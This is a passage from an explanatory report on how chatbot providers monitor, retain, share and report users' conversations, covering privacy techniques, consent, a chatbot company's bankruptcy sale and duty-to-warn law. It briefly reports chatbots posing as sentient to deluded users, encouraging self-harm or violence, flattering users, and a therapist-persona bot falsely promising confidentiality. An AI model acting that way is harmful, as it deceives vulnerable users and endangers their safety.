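Urania's guarantee also covers one conversation rather than one person. If someone has 100 chats about the same illness, the factor of 1.04 per chat compounds to more than 50. The guarantee applies only to the published results, and Google still holds the chats.

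### Transcripts that users donate

Users can also donate their chats to researchers, who can then read them in full. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that donated transcripts often capture the very long conversations of vulnerable people, which general collections of chats miss.

Moore and colleagues collected transcripts from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The transcripts contained 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so a Gemini model labelled them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its own.

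Two researchers then read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labelled suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 labelled violent. Even among people with serious problems, the model was wrong about more than a third of the messages it labelled as violent. In ordinary traffic, where violent thoughts are much rarer, it would probably be wrong about a larger share, and in an aggregate study nobody would read the messages to check.

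Reading the chats also showed how the chatbots responded. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56% of the suicidal messages, but encouraged or helped with self-harm after 10%. The paper gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts: a third of cases in two places, and 17% in another.

These percentages describe 19 unusual people. Many came through a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers left out transcripts with no sign of delusion, so the study doesn't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. They didn't include ordinary users for comparison either, so we don't know how much more the chatbots flattered these people than anyone else. People who are still deluded are unlikely to volunteer, because they don't think anything is wrong.

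Written accounts of harm are easier to collect than whole transcripts, but harder to verify. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, some of them second-hand. To protect people's privacy, the researchers have not published the reports.

### Patterns can't warn about one person

If one user is planning an attack, there may be no group of similar chats for Clio to describe. In research use, Clio would drop a group that small, or put the user's chats in a larger group with a harmless description, such as "questions about guns". Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" and can't prove that a harm is absent.

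Even a perfect description of a group of chats would not be enough to warn a victim. A provider might learn that 60 people had discussed attacking a school that week, but it couldn't tell the police which schools or which people. To do that, it would have to link the group back to accounts and read the chats, as Anthropic can in its safety investigations. Those 60 people, some of whom might only be writing fiction, would then lose the protection that made the analysis acceptable to users.

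Nor would aggregate analysis have helped much with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose messages OpenAI had already found and read.

### Chats that the provider can't read or doesn't keep

Clio and similar systems need a provider that holds readable conversations. Some services are designed so that it doesn't.

Under a **zero data retention** agreement, the provider processes a message to answer it but does not store the conversation afterwards. These agreements are mainly for businesses, such as a law firm with confidential files. Anthropic leaves trusted organisations with such agreements out of Clio, even in safety investigations. The business may still keep its own records and can investigate its own staff.

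**Sealed hardware** is a computer with a protected area that even its owner can't look into. Before sending a message, the user's phone checks a digital certificate showing which program is running there, then encrypts the message so only that program can read it. Meta uses this to let AI process private WhatsApp messages. A safety filter can run inside the sealed area, but engineers can't see which real chats it gets wrong.

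Some **encrypted chat services** encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user has, but their servers still have to read each new message to answer it. Others encrypt the history and also generate their answers inside sealed hardware.

An **open-weight model** is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it, and their messages don't have to reach the developer. If a company hosts the model for customers, that company is the provider and can monitor their chats as usual.

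| Arrangement | Checks that remain | Checks that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The model's refusals; filters that run while it answers; user reports that include the text | Later human review; searches of old chats for new harms; aggregate analysis of stored chats |
| Sealed hardware | The model's refusals; filters inside the sealed area; user reports | Human review and police referrals, unless the user shares the chat |
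| Encrypted history, ordinary server | The model's refusals; filters that run while it answers; user reports | Later review or analysis of the saved history |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The model's refusals and any filters, both under the user's control; reports that may improve later versions | Flags, human review, bans, referrals and aggregate analysis by the developer |

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test what the model can do, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the model.

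The privacy case for these arrangements is that nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a conversation that no longer exists. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may need to be sure that nobody will ever read the advice she gets. Ordinary storage requires her to trust the company's staff, its security and its future owners, while with sealed hardware she mostly has to trust the hardware and its program.

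The safety case against sealing a service is that a reviewer could have helped some of the people who will come to harm. At the made-up rates from the earlier example of a detector followed by a stronger model, a service with ten million users would have ten who are planning violence, and the two models would flag eight of them along with about 100 harmless people. Sealing the service would stop reviewers from reading those 100 people's chats and make everyone's chats safer from leaks, but reviewers would also lose eight chances to prevent an attack.

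The loss is smaller for some harms than for others. If a user is suicidal, a filter inside the sealed area could still make the chatbot respond more carefully, suggest a crisis line, or even offer to message a friend from the user's own phone. But if a user is threatening someone else, a careful reply doesn't warn the victim.

When the model is at fault, the provider may not need to identify users. A sealed system could count the chats that show signs of delusion and release only the total, with noise added for differential privacy. If the total doubled the day after an update, as might have happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the provider would have good reason to withdraw the update without reading any chats.

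## What have users agreed to, and what does monitoring cost them?

Most people use chatbots whose providers can read and store what they write, and they accepted terms allowing this when they signed up. That agreement is one possible justification for monitoring. Another is that monitoring does more good than harm, whether or not users agreed to it.

### The terms in 2026

The May 18 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the same monitoring of all content as the European policy, which OpenAI updated on August 24. Users can opt out of model training on their chats, turn off the chatbot's memory, and delete their history, but no setting turns off safety monitoring.

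The table compares how long OpenAI and Anthropic keep chats from consumer accounts. It draws on OpenAI's policies, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Type of chat | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved | Until the user deletes it | As long as reasonably necessary; the user can delete it at any time |
| Deleted | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
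| Allowed for training | A copy without the user's identity may outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity |
| Flagged or banned | No fixed limit for banned content and accounts | Up to 2 years for a flagged chat, up to 7 years for its safety scores |

Anthropic's longer retention periods begin with an automated flag, so they can apply to a harmless chat that the software misjudged. If a provider with the same rules and 100 million users wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it could keep chats from 100,000 harmless users for two years and the scores for those chats for seven. Anthropic's help page gives no shorter period for chats that a reviewer later clears.

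Anthropic can also train on a flagged conversation even if the user has opted out of training, under the privacy policy that took effect on January 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that Anthropic can link flagged content back to a user after separating the two. In an older policy, Anthropic said the purpose of such training was to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, a much narrower use than training the next Claude.

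In its Azure service for businesses, Microsoft may have an AI model check flagged material first, and its abuse-monitoring system doesn't store what that model reviews. People read the material only in some cases, such as when the model's confidence is too low.

### Why accepting the terms is weak consent

A person may sign up for ChatGPT to write a cover letter and a year later ask it about a miscarriage. When they accepted the terms, they had no reason to think about who might read the later conversation.

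The terms may also have changed by then. OpenAI revised its US policy on April 30, 2026, to disclose how it shares data for advertising, and marketing cookies are now on by default for free users, according to The Keyword. The May 18 version followed, and ConductAtlas recorded another revision on June 12, so a user who wanted to keep up would have had to read three versions in about six weeks.

Companies can also design consent requests so that people agree without thinking. When Anthropic began asking existing users in 2025 to let it train on their chats, it showed them a large "Accept" button above a much smaller training switch that was already on, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice*. Under its older policy, Anthropic had trained on ordinary chats only if users opted in.

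Chatbots sometimes contradict the terms. In a test by two US consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the exchange from a court filing. A user who read a privacy policy once, months ago, may well believe the chatbot's more recent and much friendlier statement.

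Users can't consent for other people. The man who complained about his neighbour's dog accepted the provider's terms, but the neighbour didn't, and the chat may contain the neighbour's name, job and daily routine.

OpenAI's European policy bases safety monitoring on legal obligations, the "legitimate interests" of OpenAI and others, and in some cases the need to protect someone's life, rather than on consent. European users therefore can't end the monitoring by withdrawing consent, although they can object when OpenAI relies on legitimate interests.

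If monitoring were optional, someone planning an attack could opt out. A system for protecting other people can't depend on the consent of the person who threatens them, so it needs some other justification.

### Is a published policy enough?

A company might reply that it publishes its policy and nobody has to use its chatbot. This argument deserves some weight, since people can consent to terms without reading every clause. OpenAI discloses that it monitors content, and many adults would accept some scanning in return for a useful free service, much as they accept that a bank checks their payments for fraud.

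But the alternatives aren't equally available to everyone. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible business customers and has previewed a compatible safety system that looks for risks across several interactions (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, August 19, 2026). Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT account can't get the same terms. They could run an open-weight model at home, but only if they had a powerful enough computer and knew how to set it up.

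Users also can't compare providers on what share of chats human reviewers read or how many flags are wrong. The reply therefore works fairly well for automated scanning, which users can learn about and might reasonably expect, but less well for human review.

### What users know and do

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT. The students summarised documents and drafted emails containing names, addresses and social security numbers. They didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, they concentrated on their tasks and showed limited concern for privacy.

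In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. It highlighted the details and offered to remove them, replace them with false ones or make them less specific. The students became more aware of privacy and protected more information, sometimes by editing the text themselves.

Everyone used the panel in the second session, so part of the change could have come from practice. The students were also handling invented people's details, and might have taken more care with their own. Still, if computer science students think little about privacy until something interrupts them, other users may not think about it much more.

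The same researchers surveyed the students before the sessions and at least a week afterward for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026). They cite earlier studies in which many users didn't know they could opt out of training or didn't understand how the option worked. Safety review may be even less familiar, since it has no setting that users might come across.

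Formal privacy requests are rare too. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 1,633,986 requests for access to personal data and 751,976 for deletion in 2024. The deletion requests equal about 0.15% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in spring 2025. The share in 2024 was probably somewhat higher, because ChatGPT had fewer users then. Many people may also delete chats without making a formal request. A low rate could mean that people are content, or that they don't know what the company holds.

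Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbot websites and found that together they contacted 47 outside companies, some of which even a careful reader of the terms might not expect. Several sites passed on the user's name or email address. Claude's site put a keyword from the prompt in the page title, which went to Intercom, a customer-support company. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. None of this sharing was for safety, so agreeing to monitoring for harm would not mean agreeing to it.

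### Do people hold back when they expect to be watched?

A **chilling effect** occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because someone may be watching. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This finding may not apply to chatbot monitoring, because reading about terrorism is very different from telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and people may fear a government more than a company.

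The user studies in this report can't measure how much monitoring deters people from using chatbots, because they included only current users and missed anyone who had stopped because of monitoring. The students' lack of concern suggests that many people forget about monitoring, but someone with a frightening secret may be very aware of it.

The effect could matter even if it reached only a small percentage of users. At the rates OpenAI published in 2025, about 1.8 million of its users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If fear of being reported stopped 1% of them from telling the chatbot, that would be 18,000 people a week. Some might call a friend or a crisis line instead, which could be better for them, but others might tell nobody.

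A provider could measure this by showing a clear notice about human review to a random half of its users and comparing how often the two groups mention distress. It would then need to ask volunteers from both groups whether they had found help elsewhere, because fewer mentions of distress could mean either that people had found help or that they had stopped talking about it.

### What monitoring adds to the risks of storage

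Providers would store many chats even if they never looked for harm, because users like to return to old conversations. An assessment of monitoring should therefore count only the harms to users that monitoring adds, not every leak or court order that exposes their chats.

Monitoring lets more people see users' chats. OpenAI may send "select portions of content" to outside contractors for labelling and safety work, under duties of confidentiality. Monitoring is also hard on the reviewers, whose job is to read descriptions of abuse, violence and despair.

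Monitoring also creates new records about users, such as risk scores. A risk score is a judgement about the person rather than a record of what they wrote, and it may be wrong. A mistaken referral can bring the police to someone's door, and the person may have to explain even a brief visit to their family or neighbours.

Finally, monitoring gives providers a reason to keep some chats longer, and someone else may later find another use for them.

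### Stored chats in court

In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs as possible evidence in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against it. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had to keep deleted and temporary chats from Free, Plus, Pro and Team users beyond the usual 30 days. The order didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or businesses with zero data retention.

OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a few legal and security staff could open it. Brad Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, said the newspaper would not receive the data automatically. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

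The newspaper had a legitimate reason to want the logs, because it could use them to check whether ChatGPT was reproducing its articles. But the users had no part in the dispute, and someone who had deleted a conversation about their divorce could not have guessed that a copyright case would preserve it.

Keeping chats for safety purposes exposes more of them to future court orders, although monitoring did not cause this one. A court can order a company to preserve a flagged chat from 18 months ago only if the company still has it.

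### Chat histories as an asset

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It put its platform up for sale, including private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. The company had also created internal risk scores for safety, and the sale included the scores of users it had flagged, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

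Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, made the opening bid of $10 million. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026), the judge approved it as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave. The deal depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

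The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially children's chats, and that the agreement did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, Character.ai denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the new owner will run the platform, users will keep their characters and chat histories, and under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The sale still needed approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

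Transferring the chats benefits people who still use the app, since many would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years. But Character.AI had only 12 million monthly users worldwide, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). Even if all of them were American and each had one account, about nine million US accounts would belong to people who no longer use the app and gain nothing from the transfer.

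It is also unclear what users had agreed to. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on July 1, while the company was trying to sell its assets. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in to the sale of their data. The new owner could ask active users for consent when they next log in, and delete the chats of people who never reply. That would reduce the value of the purchase, but the lost value would come from the data of people who hadn't agreed to the sale.

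OpenAI's US and European policies also allow it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy. A user who trusts a provider's current staff may therefore have their data passed to an owner they can't yet identify.

### Children and teenagers

OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The parent's agreement can't fully replace the child's, because the child may be writing about the parent. Children are also less able to foresee how a conversation might matter years later. This is a reason to watch more closely for danger to them, but also to keep and reuse less of what they write.

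The protection they get in return is uneven. In October 2026, CCDH, by then renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, linked four ChatGPT accounts for invented 13-year-olds to parent accounts in four countries. Researchers used each teenage account to ask the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the British and Irish parent accounts received warnings within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian accounts received none.

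Four accounts are far too few to estimate a rate, since two alerts in four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The accounts were also new, and Common Sense Media's testers found that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. The system may therefore work better for regular users than CCDH's test suggests, but a child whose first conversation is about suicide needs help before weeks of history have built up.

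It is hard to exclude children's chats from a sale. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Users who were 17 then are adults now, and the company's promise to leave out "accounts of under-18 users" may not cover what they wrote as children. It may also not cover children who gave a false date of birth. The attorneys general asked for protection based on the user's age at the time of the chat, which would cover users who have since turned 18 but not necessarily those who gave a false date of birth.

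### People in crisis

An adult in a suicidal crisis may want privacy when they most need someone to intervene. Neither privacy nor intervention always takes priority, so it helps to ask people what they would want while they are well. Someone who names a trusted contact in advance has actually chosen who should know, unlike someone who only clicked "Accept".

A provider that reads a person's chat to get them help should use it only for that. If a woman describes an overdose and the provider messages her sister, the emergency doesn't justify training a model on what she wrote or selling it.

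### Whose privacy, and whose safety?

Victims' families have a strong answer to the argument from consent. The children who died in Tumbler Ridge had not accepted OpenAI's terms, but they bore the consequences of its decision not to call the police. Adam Raine's parents could also argue that scoring a boy's messages already intrudes on his privacy, and that he benefits little if nobody acts on the scores. Both arguments support acting on strong warnings, but they don't show that the company should collect more of them.

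Civil-liberties groups have reason to worry that monitoring could expand to new targets. OpenAI's policies allow it to share data with authorities if it determines "in our sole discretion" that a user has broken its terms, even if the user has broken no law. OpenAI can also change those terms. With new instructions, a system built to find planned murders could look for political organising or illegal abortions.

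Chatbot companies could learn from therapists, who have to take both safety and trust seriously. A good therapist explains at the start when they would break confidentiality, and can ask a patient what they meant before calling anyone. A chatbot could easily give a similar explanation. Asking what the user meant is harder, because the reviewer who decides whether to alert anyone usually sees only a transcript and never speaks to the user.

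Companies can point out that nobody else is in a position to notice the danger, and that critics will blame them both for missing an attack and for reporting an innocent person. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an "AI privilege" to protect conversations with chatbots, much as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege is compatible with rare emergency referrals, which doctors also make, but it fits poorly with a policy that lets the company decide for itself when to share conversations.

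### A test of proportionality

These positions are easier to compare if we look at one act at a time. A response is proportionate if its likely benefit justifies its cost to the people it affects, which depends on four things:

- **Gravity:** how serious is the harm that the provider is trying to prevent?
- **Accuracy:** how likely is it that this user or conversation really presents that harm?
- **Intrusion:** how much does the response cost the user, and would something milder work?
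- **Remedy:** can a person who was wrongly flagged find out, object and have the mistake corrected?

In the case of the man who wrote that he could kill his neighbour over the barking dog, the possible harm is murder, but the message is very weak evidence of it. Software can reasonably score the message, since that does him little harm. A high score might justify a second automated check, but it would not justify a police visit. If he went on to ask when the neighbour was usually alone, a reviewer would have good reason to read the conversation, and further evidence of a plan might justify a referral.

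A more intrusive response needs more accurate evidence, even when the suspected crime is murder. In the earlier example, only about one in 1,100 flagged users was planning violence. Having a second model review all their conversations might be sensible, but sending the police to all of them would mean about 1,100 visits for each person planning violence.

The same test applies to what happens afterwards. Keeping a confirmed attacker's record could help a provider recognise their next account. Keeping a seven-year score for a novelist whom a reviewer has cleared prevents almost no harm, so the provider should delete or correct it. Selling a chat history prevents no harm, so safety can't justify it and the seller needs the user's agreement.

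Remedies for users are the least developed part of monitoring. Europeans can object to some processing and complain to a data protection authority. Australians can report OpenAI if they think its automated moderation has broken the company's own terms, according to OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act*. But users must first suspect that something has happened, and those who are wrongly flagged often have no reason to.

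A provider could tell users, some months after the review, that a person had read one of their chats and found nothing wrong. Someone planning an attack would learn little from not receiving such a notice, because most users would never receive one. The notices might scare some users away, but they would give people wronged by the monitoring a chance to object.

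## What does the law require companies to monitor, report or keep private?

No Canadian law clearly required OpenAI to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter when it decided not to in June 2025. Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that banks have to report suspected money laundering and health professionals have to report some dangerous patients, while AI companies set their own thresholds for reporting.

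As a rough summary of US law, a provider does not have to look for threats of violence, and probably does not have to report those it finds. It may report a threat voluntarily in an emergency, and it must hand over data when it receives the right legal order. The rules for child sexual abuse material are stricter.

### Child abuse material

US federal law requires online providers that know of apparent child sexual abuse material on their service to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, and to preserve what they reported for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000, or $1 million for a repeat offence. But the law does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the material.

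OpenAI chose to scan for the material, but had to report what it found to the CyberTipline. The law penalizes providers that don't report material they know about, but a provider that never looked would seldom learn of any, and wouldn't be penalized for not knowing.

One reason for this is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Congress ordered providers to search everybody's messages, defendants could argue that the provider had searched on the government's behalf without a warrant, and ask the court to exclude the evidence. A law ordering providers to scan chats for planned shootings would raise the same problem.

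Federal law imposes no comparable duty to report threats of violence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, but not a user describing a plan to shoot people in a mall.

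### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

A court can still hold a company liable for keeping quiet when no statute required it to speak. The leading American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A student at Berkeley had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman or her family, and about two months later the student killed her.

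The reasoning in *Tarasoff* and the cases that followed it has three steps:

1. **Special relationship.** People ordinarily have no legal duty to control someone else or to warn that person's victims. The court made an exception for therapists because of their relationship with the patient.
2. **Foreseeable danger.** The duty arises when the therapist concludes that the patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have concluded this by the standards of the profession.
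3. **Identifiable victim.** In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill some unspecified child in his neighbourhood. The county that released him had nobody in particular to warn.

A therapist who meets all three conditions must take reasonable care to protect the victim. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. Therapists can fulfill the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

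According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" does. The comparison with therapists is imperfect, because a therapist accepts each patient, meets them repeatedly and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, while OpenAI has more than a billion users and has never met them. But its staff had read this user's messages and considered calling the police, which is more attention than most companies' customers receive.

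The plaintiffs rely heavily on what OpenAI knew. The first suit, filed in March 2026, alleged that the company knew the shooter was planning a mass attack (Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Survivors who sued in September call OpenAI's silence a "conscious decision" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). In its suit, British Columbia emphasizes the staff recommendation that OpenAI's leaders allegedly rejected (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

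If these allegations are true, they are strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable. They are weaker evidence of a special relationship, since knowing about a danger doesn't by itself create a duty to warn. The requirement of an identifiable victim may be an even bigger obstacle. OpenAI says the chats mention neither the school nor any plaintiff, and a threat against shoppers in Edmonton looks more like the 1980 case than like *Tarasoff*. A court could decide that a duty to warn the police doesn't require an identifiable victim, because the police can investigate a suspect without knowing who the victim will be, but that would extend the old rule.

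The plaintiffs also make an argument that does not depend on *Tarasoff*. According to Michigan Public (2026), they claim in the April suit that ChatGPT was a defective product and that the attack was "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". A manufacturer can be liable for harm its own product causes even if it has no special relationship with the victim. This argument depends on what ChatGPT told the shooter and whether that affected the attack, rather than on whether OpenAI should have called the police.

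OpenAI also says the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel quotes its argument that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools. If the cases move there, the court could consider *Tarasoff* as a foreign precedent but would not have to follow it. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering, so the plaintiffs have a financial reason to prefer California.

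In another suit, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff read the messages months in advance. If the Florida court imposed a duty on a company that had not noticed the danger, providers would have to look for threats as well as act on the ones they found.

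The widow also argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). An earlier Florida case gives her some support. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of a mother's claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google settled litigation over a teenager's suicide in early 2026 (McLauchlan, 2026, *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*), which left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

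McLauchlan's own subject is a Canadian case in which there was no third person to warn. A 24-year-old developer in Montréal died by suicide in July 2025, and her mother alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with her daughter and kept engaging without flagging the danger. The suit is based on negligence and product liability, among other claims, and joins about a dozen similar ones in San Francisco.

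### Would liability make companies report too much?

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot provider has a duty to warn. If a court imposes one, companies may start reporting people on very weak evidence, because they would be liable for the attacks they missed, while false alarms would mostly harm other people.

If a missed attack costs a provider $50 million in damages and a mistaken referral costs it $5,000 in staff time and complaints, the provider saves money by referring anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking. The threshold was about 1%, a hundred times higher, in the earlier example, which counted the harm to the person wrongly reported.

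Banking shows how a duty to report can encourage unnecessary reports. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because they can be penalised for missing a report but rarely are for filing an unnecessary one. Investigators can leave a dubious bank report in a database until they need it, but they can't set aside a report of a planned shooting, so each weak referral could send police to someone's home.

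OpenAI has used this concern to defend its decision. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy says the company believes "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced. The Centre partly shares this worry, and adds that mandatory reporting helps only once harm is close, whereas safer design could prevent some of these situations.

Missed attacks also do harm, and a company that faces no liability for them has too little reason to act. Legislators could deal with both problems by setting a threshold in law and protecting providers that follow it in good faith from lawsuits over either kind of mistake. It would be hard to write a threshold that reviewers could apply to messages as vague as most of the shooter's may have been.

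### Crisis protocols

Legislators have so far found it easier to regulate how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis. California's SB 243 and a New York law both require companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. Both define companion chatbots by their ability to sustain a human-like relationship, so the laws may cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as apps marketed as companions.

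Canada's Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026, would go further. The table compares it with the two state laws, using the bill's text from the Parliament of Canada and an analysis by the law firm Gowling WLG.

| | California (SB 243) | New York | Canada (Bill C-34, proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | Not yet |
| Trigger | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same, or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone |
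| Required response | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service | Interrupt the chat at once and direct the user to a service where they can reach a human being |
| Reporting | Yearly to the state from July 1, 2027 | No yearly report to the state | A published digital safety plan |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater |

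A chatbot can't respond to a suicidal message without recognising it, so these laws in effect require automated monitoring. They don't require a person to read the chat or call anyone. The two state protocols don't cover a user who threatens other people.

California's yearly reports must include the number of times a provider referred users to a crisis service, but no personal information about those users. This will be the first regular official count of its kind, but like OpenAI's count of police referrals, it won't show how many referrals were justified.

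The Canadian trigger is broader and harder to apply. If the man with the noisy neighbour writes "I could kill him", it is unclear whether he has expressed an intention. A cautious provider would interrupt him, because an unnecessary interruption costs it little and failing to make a necessary one might cost it millions. A crisis worker might calm him down, but probably wouldn't know who the neighbour was.

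### May a provider go to the police?

The main US limit on voluntary disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Where it applies, a provider may not disclose the contents of users' communications to anybody, including the police, unless an exception allows it. One exception permits, but does not require, disclosure in an emergency. The provider must believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, but that belief doesn't have to be correct.

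This exception fits OpenAI's original test of an imminent threat better than the looser 2026 criteria. If a reviewer believes a user will attack someone eventually but not soon, it's harder to argue that the police need the chat without delay. The Act might therefore have made a June 2025 referral of the Tumbler Ridge shooter legally doubtful, unless the company could rely on another exception, such as consent.

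It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for companies that store or process data for customers. A chatbot service stores and processes text, but it doesn't carry messages between people, because users are writing to the company's own model. The Act protects stored data only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents for purposes other than storage and processing, and chatbot users typically agree to terms that allow monitoring and sometimes training. Broader access under those terms weakens the argument that the Act protects users.

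Judge Corley considered the question in her order of December 3, 2026. OpenAI had cited the Act, the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons to keep the shooter's chats sealed. The Canadian Press reports that she found OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, she also found that OpenAI had not shown it was unable to consent to disclosure. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent, and the recipient here may be OpenAI itself. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that she reached the same conclusion about the shooter's second account.

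On the Act, Corley found only that OpenAI hadn't met its burden of justifying the sealing of court papers. That is narrower than a ruling that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, and another company with a better argument could persuade another judge. On the other two points, Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and that in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest.

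If the Act covers chatbots, the companies that run them have a strong defence against outsiders who demand chats, but less freedom to refer users to the police. The duty to report child abuse material also uses the Act's definitions of a provider, so a court ruling that chatbots fall outside those definitions would cast doubt on whether chatbot companies have to report it.

### When must a provider hand chats over?

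Under the Stored Communications Act, the police can get basic account details, such as a name and payment records, with a subpoena. They generally need a warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause, to get the contents of messages. From January to June 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

That is 794 requests in six months, or a little over four a day, for a service with more than a billion users. Fewer than one in five were for content. A request can cover several accounts, so the number of people affected may be higher.

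Private lawsuits have exposed far more conversations. In the newspapers' copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million chats, and in December 2025 she refused to reconsider. She found that OpenAI had not shown that its users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

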